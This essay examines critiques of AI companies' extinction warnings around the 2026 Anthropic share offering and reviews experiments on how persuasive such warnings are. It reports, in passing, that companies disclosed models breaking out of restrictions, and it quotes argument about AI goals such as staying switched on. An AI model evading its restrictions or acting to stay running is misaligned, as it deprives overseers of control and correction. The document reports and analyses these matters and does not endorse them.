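Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Business reporters, including Hoffman and Goswami (2026) in *How do you price the end of the world?*, were soon discussing extinction as a risk factor for the two offerings. On 19 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The share price closed 17% higher on the first day.

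### Danger as advertising

The best-known charge is that warnings about AI's dangers help sell it. Richard Seymour made it from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The pitch is that a machine that could destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and so deserves an extraordinary share of society's money. Seymour also thinks the warnings are false, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says researchers use "goals" as shorthand for the outputs a model regularly produces, and the people giving warnings then treat those goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as staying switched on.

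In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, allows that the danger may be real but says that the warnings advertise the product anyway, "intentional or not". Serazio's reasoning is that software that could end civilisation can surely answer work emails.

Alarm about AI looks like a poor way for companies to win customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and several chief executives said privately that they feared a movement to ban AI. The charge that the warnings are self-serving is more plausible when the audience is investors. When Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked an S&P analyst whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, the analyst said "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence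 went further and argued that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments that could have put off buying it will have to buy it to defend themselves. Singh also thought the attention was just what a company wants while it is promoting a share offering.

Other investors disagreed. One told Peck that some of them feared the White House would respond to the talk of doom by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute their own shares. Another was far more worried about an ordinary operational failure, like the faulty update that once wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value. These are a few opinions from before the sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so the warnings didn't scare buyers away, but it was growing so fast that it might have raised as much without them. The prospectus's warning of "existential risks to humanity" doesn't support the charge either, since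 securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong.

凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers a discussion in which TechCrunch's editors disagreed about the same question. Kirsten Korosec suggested that when companies disclose that their models have broken out of restrictions, they may be showing off without meaning to. Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents were too messy to be publicity and seemed to come from companies that had not fully mastered their own models.

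### Less room for present harms

Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harms already under way. Seymour makes this charge as well as the first, and Anthony Ha raised it in the TechCrunch discussion, citing jobs and data centres' energy use. The companies would gain because regulators can fine them for present harms but can do very little about hypothetical ones.

Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* focuses more on who counts as an expert than on how much coverage AI gets. Ball argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose machines nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists in September assumed that the people building the technology knew best and hardly examined where the claims came from. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this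 account, even hostile coverage benefits the industry as long as its staff remain the authorities.

Amodei's public statements fit badly with the claim that he is trying to distract people from AI's other harms. His September essay lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside loss of control. In 2025 he warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. He would be unlikely to keep predicting job losses if he wanted the press to forget about them. His list does leave out the energy use that Ha mentioned, and extinction warnings could draw attention away from present harms even if nobody intends it. Researchers have tested for this effect by showing people extinction warnings and then asking them about present harms.

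### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the rules that govern it written to its advantage. An alarmed government might demand tests and audits that a large company can easily afford and a small one can't, or decide that only a few trusted companies should build powerful AI.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Donald Trump's AI czar and still advises him, has pressed this charge hardest. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because it "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). After Amodei's essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Conservative outlets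 took up his argument. Bolt (2026) argued in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that nobody needs Washington's permission to slow down, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) ran under a line accusing the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) reached a similar conclusion from nearly opposite politics. He wants more regulation than Amodei does. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public and that every proposal in Amodei's essay suits Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of everyone. Karpf also doubts that the embedded evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earned that much would depend on the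 industry's own funders for their pay, while those who earned a fifth of it would soon apply to Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

Matthew Petti makes a libertarian version of this argument in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026). He blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that leave AI less transparent and concentrated in fewer companies. If he is right, capture could happen without anyone planning it.

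Some of Amodei's own words help his critics. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a limit on everyone's rate of progress does tend to keep the leader in the lead. His follow-up essay proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general (discussed point by point in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The speed limit would bind the biggest companies first, because a start-up years behind them isn't close to it. Auditing could hurt smaller firms, depending on how large a company has to be before the law applies. The companies most likely to lose out are those just behind the leaders, which are the ones a cartel would want to hold back.

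One reasonable answer to Sacks's challenge is that a company that slows down alone gives up its lead to competitors it considers less careful. But the same reasoning would excuse almost anything a company did until its competitors agreed to slow down too. Anthropic could have made its case more convincing with a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because it would be expensive for someone who didn't believe it. Postponing its share offering would have been one, and would have cost much more than letting evaluators into the building.

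Sacks and Karpf even overlap on the remedy. Neither wants AI companies to design their own supervision. Sacks would rather discipline them through product liability than through a system of approvals, and Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do far more to hold the industry liable for harm.

### A pretext for political control

Trump gave the bluntest version on 14 September, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also likened the fears to warnings about climate change, which he rejects too (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, 2026) asks whether the alarm is an excuse for global control. On this view, a frightened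 public will let governments or international bodies take charge of a technology they could not otherwise control.

This charge and the capture charge both come from the American right, but they are hard to combine. Under the capture charge, the winners are a few companies, while under this one they are the officials who would restrain those companies. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reported that Trump asked why AI bosses would want to be regulated. Sacks's theory answers that question by casting the bosses as schemers.

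*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Anthropic had reason not to arrange it, because the researcher called the company irresponsible in front of more than a hundred million people shortly before its share offering. Coxon also asked for more than Amodei did. He wrote that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, whereas Amodei's essay says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress.

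### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gave the fullest answer to these charges on 15 October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He is not neutral, since he helped write the *AI 2027* scenario. He calls the marketing, distraction and capture stories all "clearly false", for three reasons.

**Independent experts are just as worried.** Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and people who left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions.

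This is good evidence that the fear doesn't come from being paid by AI companies. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are *just as* concerned, because Alexander gives no comparable figure for company staff. He is also wrong to say that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since Hinton worked for Google until 2023, though his leaving helps Alexander's case. Giving up a job makes a person's stated concern more credible, and Ha likewise distinguished Coxon, who lost his job over his opinion, from executives who talk about risk and stay. But former employees who feel calm about AI have no reason to announce it, so the public resignations probably make ex-staff look more worried than they are. The resignations also reveal little about the motives of colleagues who kept their jobs and their shares.

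**The leaders of AI companies were afraid of AI before they had companies.** Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion about AI risk that included Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei was not working in technology then. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and on a podcast that year he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired an adviser that year, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body.

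Hedley's coalition looks a lot like the plan of September 2026, so it is very hard to argue that Amodei invented either his fear or his remedy for the share offering. But his history can't rule out that self-interest affects what he says now. In the September essay he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to be worth studying. OpenAI was ahead then, and by Karpf's account Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei changed his mind. His explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that he changed his mind because his company was winning. A belief he has held since 2013 is consistent with both explanations.

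Seymour grants that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he points out that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had bought. The fear came before the company, as Alexander says, but it then became one of the reasons people joined and funded the company. Of the many people who had similar worries in 2013, those who can now get the world's attention are largely the ones who built a business on them.

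Sincerity doesn't make anyone a good forecaster either. In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026) accepts that the industry's leaders may be well-intentioned and sincere, but still calls them "zealous ideologues" who deserve no deference. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and colleagues thought GPT-2, a feeble text generator by later standards, was too dangerous to release. Alexander similarly describes Amodei at OpenAI as anxious to the point of paranoia and repeatedly insisting that the work was too dangerous to publish. Alexander takes this as proof that the fear is real, while Sharp sees a reason to discount it, and they can both be right.

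**The plots would be "incredibly dumb".** This objection has considerable merit. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which no company planning a share offering would choose to provoke. A plot to capture regulators would also have needed help from an administration whose president was calling the danger a hoax. But a message that is foolish to give voters can still be useful with investors, as the Axios report pointed out months earlier, and companies do try things that turn out badly.

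The bigger weakness in Alexander's argument is that the more careful critics never alleged a plot. Serazio says "intentional or not", Seymour and Karpf accept that the speakers believe themselves, and Korosec thought many of the worries were genuine. Alexander's evidence seriously weakens the claim that the warnings are orchestrated, but does much less against the claim that they are sincere and also happen to benefit the people who give them.

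### When belief is the reason to build

Some critics inside the technology world worry about the warnings because they are sincere. Coxon reported that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes and race anyway, because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Seymour describes the same reasoning, and says that for these companies "the risk is the justification". Companies that sincerely believe their rivals will destroy the world have a reason to keep building whatever happens to sales, while a marketing claim is useful only as long as it sells.

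Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, brings this objection against Alexander himself. Alexander opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the advice that anyone at a leading AI company who thinks the company is reckless should leave and tell the world. According to Buterin, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use that lead to make it safe. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens, thinks this amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of other technologists, because in both a few people who consider themselves the good ones hurry to get power first. Showing that Amodei has been frightened since 2013 doesn't answer this objection and may strengthen it.

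### The interests of people who dismiss the risk

Critics apply this scrutiny less often to those who say there is nothing to fear. Sacks is a technology investor. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that Americans' distrust of AI is contributing to an innovation gap that China is winning, and a slowdown in AI would hurt his company's sales. Trump had made winning the AI race against China a priority, and Serazio describes AI spending as propping up the American economy, which any president would want to protect. Some sceptics also have reputations at stake. Bender co-wrote the book *The AI Con* and would lose some standing if the warnings proved right.

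If anything, self-interest is easier to see when people say AI is safe. A chief executive who says his product might kill everyone helps himself with some audiences and hurts himself with others. An investor or chip seller who says the product is safe and the government should leave it alone has much less to lose.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is an awkward case for both camps. Alexander mentions in a parenthesis that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, and leaves readers to draw the conclusion. But LeCun dismissed these fears for years before he had that company, though he worked for Meta at the time, so he is also sincere by the test Alexander uses to clear Amodei.

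## Whether extinction warnings persuade less than familiar harms

One direct comparison supports campaigners who would rather talk about jobs and children than about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans judge short messages about AI in a MaxDiff test. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. But a ranking is weak evidence about persuasion, and experiments comparing people who read an extinction warning with people who read nothing show that such warnings change some beliefs. We know much less about whether they change beliefs more or less than warnings about jobs, or whether either kind leads people to act.

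### The ranking test

The other three themes were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and each theme had three messages. Every participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. The team wanted to find out what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, or a little over three times per participant. The team kept the messages to similar lengths and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

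The theme of children was the most consistent, with its three messages doing about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Participants tended to pick inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling themes. The paper's abstract overstates the detailed results when it calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics". Extinction came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

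Three messages are very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three different extinction messages might have scored better or worse, and surveying more people would not have shown which. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small selection of possible messages.

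The score for weapons also fits poorly with the theory that people shut out reminders of death. The message about weapons of mass destruction concerned mass death, yet it scored higher than the messages about inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues think current worries about global security raised its score, which is plausible.

### What a last place can't show

Everyone in the test read the same pool of messages, and nobody gave an opinion on AI before and after reading them, so the theme that ranked last could still have been persuasive. If the six themes would have raised support for regulation by 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points, the last-place theme would still have produced a four-point gain, which most campaigns would be very glad to have.

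The test also assumed that people know what persuades them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives some reason to doubt that they do. The group polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. One argument was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates.

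With roughly 45 readers per argument, chance could easily have moved the dummy argument a few places in the ranking, and the pollsters call the exercise "small and scrappy". Still, readers' ratings of how compelling an argument was corresponded only loosely to changes in their beliefs.

Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a further reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore feel compelling without giving people anything to ask of a politician.

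### Extinction headlines with a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in all, that tested the criticism by Richard Seymour and others that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected data.

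Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening sentences, about either extinction, present harms, or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not tone.

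The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved average answers compared with the control group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses in total. Even if no headline affected anyone, three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward.

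| Belief | Study (2024) | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Same | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Same | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
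| Present harms are likely within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a big impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In both studies that used the five-point scale, the headlines modestly strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point (6% or 7% of the scale's range). On the ten-point scale, the increase was only about half as large relative to the scale's range, and it could have been due to chance.

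Only one of the seven estimates for present harms shows a decrease. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, but the difference of 0.42 points just misses the adjusted threshold. The larger June study found no such drop. The only clear change came in February, when extinction headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause present harms. So worrying about one danger does not seem to reduce worry about another. All groups still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

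Seymour's charge could still be true of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, points out that the experiments leave open whether extinction talk affects funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi's measure of capability was also flawed. They asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and realised after the first study that this probably mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. Someone who has just read five headlines about machines escaping control might agree that AI could do such a thing without expecting it to happen. Their article also concentrates on the effect of the extinction headlines and does not compare it with the effect of the headlines about present harms. Campaigners need that comparison, and someone could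 make it because the data are public.

### Longer warnings

Longer texts seem to move people further. In a May 2024 survey experiment of 3,165 Americans, one group read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks and another read a 426-word article about its benefits. A control group read only the one-sentence definition of AI that everybody saw. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered expectations for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI further fell by a reported 0.67 points among those who read about risks, but the paper gives identical figures for a different question, so one of the two may be a copying error.

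The same article raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on expectations. This is one reason the experiment supports the extinction camp less than it appears to. Another is that the article dealt with mistakes by AI systems, unfeeling robots, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write, so the experiment largely tested familiar harms. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this removed impatient readers from only some of the groups and made the comparison less fair than random assignment would have left it.

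In an earlier American experiment, some people read a message closer to an extinction warning, a single sentence saying that AI would bring dangers, disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among them and 58% among people who read no message.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a test in which 1,200 Americans either read one of three full-length articles on the danger of very powerful future systems or were in a control group. All three articles raised perceived risk and support for regulation, though the most frightening one did not raise support for regulation the most. This is probably the most direct evidence that extinction warnings can change what people want from government as well as what they believe.

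The longest warning was in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study that mainly tested whether readers react differently when a text describes AI in human terms, for instance by saying that models "think". It found little sign that they do. To check that reading could change anyone's views within one session, the researchers gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Of the 100 people in this "Doomsday" group, 97 passed a reading test and stayed in the analysis.

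Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more probable if views changed than if they did not, but it doesn't measure how large the change was. The factor was about 147,000 for views on whether AI is good or bad for society, which became more negative. It was 37 for confidence in safety testing, which fell. For views on whether AI would replace human workers such as doctors and teachers, the data were seven times more probable if there was no change.

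The result for loss of control, the belief closest to an extinction warning, was inconclusive, possibly because of the questions used. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked about control and safety testing with different items before and after the reading, and everyone had the items in the same order. The new items could therefore have caused a change in the average or hidden a real one. The question about society was the same both times, so that finding is the most reliable of the three. But it comes from comparing the 97 readers with their own earlier answers rather than with the other groups, so it doesn't use the random assignment.

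### Job losses under the same test

If familiar harms make better messages, a message about them should also persuade more than no message. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. One group read a statement they knew to be fictitious, in which a politician said that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and a control group read nothing.

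The gloomy statement was persuasive. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and the statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points.

Battiston and colleagues let participants choose among three real petitions they had set up on Change.org, one favourable to AI, one against it and one balanced. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The gloomy statement did not significantly change this share, while the optimistic and balanced statements lowered it by 3 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. Only about 3% of the whole sample went to the website and signed.

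The persuasion effect also faded. When the team questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any particular policy. With roughly 750 people left in each group, the follow-up could have missed an effect of three or four points, so part of the original 6.7-point effect may have remained. An American presidential election and the fall of the German government also happened between the two surveys.

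Telling people that job losses are close doesn't seem to help much either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which participants read that AI capable of replacing workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. This seems to conflict with Trippenbach and colleagues' expectation that near and personal dangers engage people most, since losing work is a personal danger for anyone with a job.

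### Studies without a control group

The largest effects come from studies that survey people before and after a warning, without a control group. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an early example, which Alexia Georgiadis ran by spring 2023 for the organisation, whose purpose is to raise awareness of existential risks. In ten surveys of 50 people each, American and Dutch participants read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears or one whose title called it Elon Musk's last warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

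Participants also listed three events that could cause human extinction, before and after seeing a warning. Georgiadis counted the warning as effective for anyone who added AI to the list or moved it up. By that measure, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the warning. But someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally list AI. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted.

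Some people change their answers for no particular reason, so a control group matters. In AI Impacts' main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates after reading an argument and 15% lowered them, with an average rise of only 1.3 percentage points. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Forty people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but nearly every other study tested warnings without counterarguments, and outside surveys most warnings draw a reply.

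Asking people whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In the pilot behind *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% said they were more concerned after about three minutes, but some of them were surely being polite.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a more careful study of this type, based on the Harvard event of March 2026. Greg Kestin, who moderated the event, and Nate Soares, who spoke at it, wrote the study, so they had a stake in its results. Soares talked for 13 minutes about the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both the before and after surveys.

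The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped because people chose from ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range. A few people moving from one range to the next can therefore shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate, and 6 lowered it.

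Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found only a minor and inconclusive shift when AI experts read material on safety. These results fit the idea that people learn from a warning the first time they hear it, but newcomers may also be more likely to defer to the speaker.

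The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard question added the condition that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The study can't show how a sceptical audience would react. It also can't separate the force of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the same room, or from the chance that unimpressed people skipped the second survey. That survey took place straight after the talk, and there was no later one.

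### Believing a warning and acting on it

Extinction warnings can come last in the MaxDiff test and still change beliefs in the experiments. A woman who reads about extinction might raise her estimate of its likelihood from 10% to 15%, yet still say that losing her job would be more likely to make her call her representative. She would count as persuaded in an experiment and as a vote for jobs in a MaxDiff test.

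Extinction warnings may also have more room to change beliefs, because fewer people start out convinced. Two thirds of Battiston and colleagues' control group already expected AI to reduce employment. Such people may find a message about jobs compelling because they already agree with it.

Some people also accept that the danger is real but object to ranking it so high. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other priorities mattered more. Rethink Priorities notes that people who dislike the comparison might still support action to reduce the risk.

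So Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right that extinction is a poor motive for most people. They have less evidence for their claim that familiar harms are a good one. Battiston and colleagues' statement about jobs is the closest thing to a proper test, and it did not change people's willingness to sign a petition. A message about a child's death might do better than a politician's speech about employment, but a high ranking is not enough to show that it would.

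None of these studies found that an extinction warning caused backlash on average, though AI Impacts' small round with counterarguments came closest. A minority may still have reacted that way, but most of the samples were too small to detect one. On this evidence, a plain warning is more likely to have a small effect than to alienate an audience.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how long the effect lasts. Apart from Battiston and colleagues, the researchers measured opinion in the same session as the message, and an effect that lasts an hour is of limited use to a campaign. But campaigns repeat their messages, so a single reading of one text could also understate the effect of a year of warnings.

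### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions with a single large experiment that randomly assigns people to five groups. One group would read about jobs, one about children and one about extinction. A fourth would read about a familiar harm and then extinction, the order PauseAI advises its spokespeople to use, and a control group would read something unrelated of the same length. Each theme would need ten or more messages, written by people who believe in that approach, so that one badly worded message could not determine the theme's result. Some of the extinction messages should describe a real incident, because the focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found catastrophic risk more plausible after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face.

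Everyone would then answer the same questions: how likely extinction is, where AI ranks among the country's problems, and whether they support an age limit for chatbots and a limit on training the most powerful systems. At the end, they could send a real message to their legislator. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later.

Measuring action would determine how large the study needs to be, because so few people act. If 3% of the control group wrote to a legislator, the study would need about 5,300 people in each group, or 26,500 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. If only a quarter of them came back after a month, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, the researchers could reliably detect lasting differences in opinion of about five points, but not much smaller ones.

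The answer about limits on the most powerful systems would be the most informative, because it would show whether concern about jobs or children extends to support for those limits, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope and Soares doubts. If no group wrote to its legislators more often than the control group did, the obstacle would be something other than the message wording that both sides argue about.

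## Whether the messenger decides how a warning is received

Most of the experiments on extinction warnings left out the speaker. Hoes and Gilardi gave people newspaper-style headlines, and AI Impacts gave them bare arguments. Outside a study, people hear a warning from somebody, often somebody they already have an opinion of. Psychologists have studied source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy an audience judges a messenger to be, since the 1940s. Their experiments give some idea of how much influence a messenger loses when listeners suspect an ulterior motive, whether or not the suspicion is fair.

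### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale history students read a booklet of four short articles on open questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts, and ended by naming its supposed source. For the submarine article, some students saw the physicist Robert Oppenheimer named as the source, and others saw Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, which the students had no obvious reason to connect with the booklet, 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

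Hovland and Weiss counted how often readers moved toward an article's conclusion and subtracted how often they moved away. Across the four topics, the net shift was 23% when the article was attributed to a trusted source and 6.6% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. For the article on submarines, it was 36% with Oppenheimer as the source and zero with Pravda.

The students learned about equally well from both kinds of source, getting 84% of quiz questions right after reading a trusted one and 82% after a distrusted one. So distrust made them less likely to accept the argument but hardly affected how well they learned it. Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving both about 12 to 14% higher than before the reading. Hovland and Weiss explained this "sleeper effect" by supposing that the students still remembered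 the argument but no longer thought of its source when the subject came up.

If the same thing happens with AI, someone who dismisses a chief executive's warning in September may find it more reasonable in October, after half forgetting who gave it. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people associate a messenger so closely with a position that thinking of the issue reminds them of the person. That is probably true of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the news coverage of autumn 2026 may have made it true of Dario Amodei.

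The main results come from only 61 students and varied a lot by topic. On whether television would close cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist whom 21% trusted was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine, which 89% trusted. The study also had no unsigned version of the articles, so, as Hovland and Weiss pointed out, they couldn't tell whether trusted names had increased an article's effect or distrusted names had reduced it. A campaign would have to recruit trusted names to get any benefit in the first case, but in the second it could simply leave out distrusted ones.

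### Expertise, honesty and bias

Oppenheimer was a more expert source on atomic power than a newspaper, and the students also thought him more honest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from that of perceived honesty. A messenger needs both expertise and honesty to be credible. LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source* quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who argues that an expert who misleads people is as unreliable a guide as a sincere person who knows little.

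Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, varied a source's expertise and bias independently. They asked people to value imaginary used cars using estimates from sources who had examined them. Each source knew either a lot or a little about cars, and was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral. People gave more weight to estimates from sources with more expertise. The head of an AI company is rather like an expert who is a friend of the seller, since both know the product well and want it to sell.

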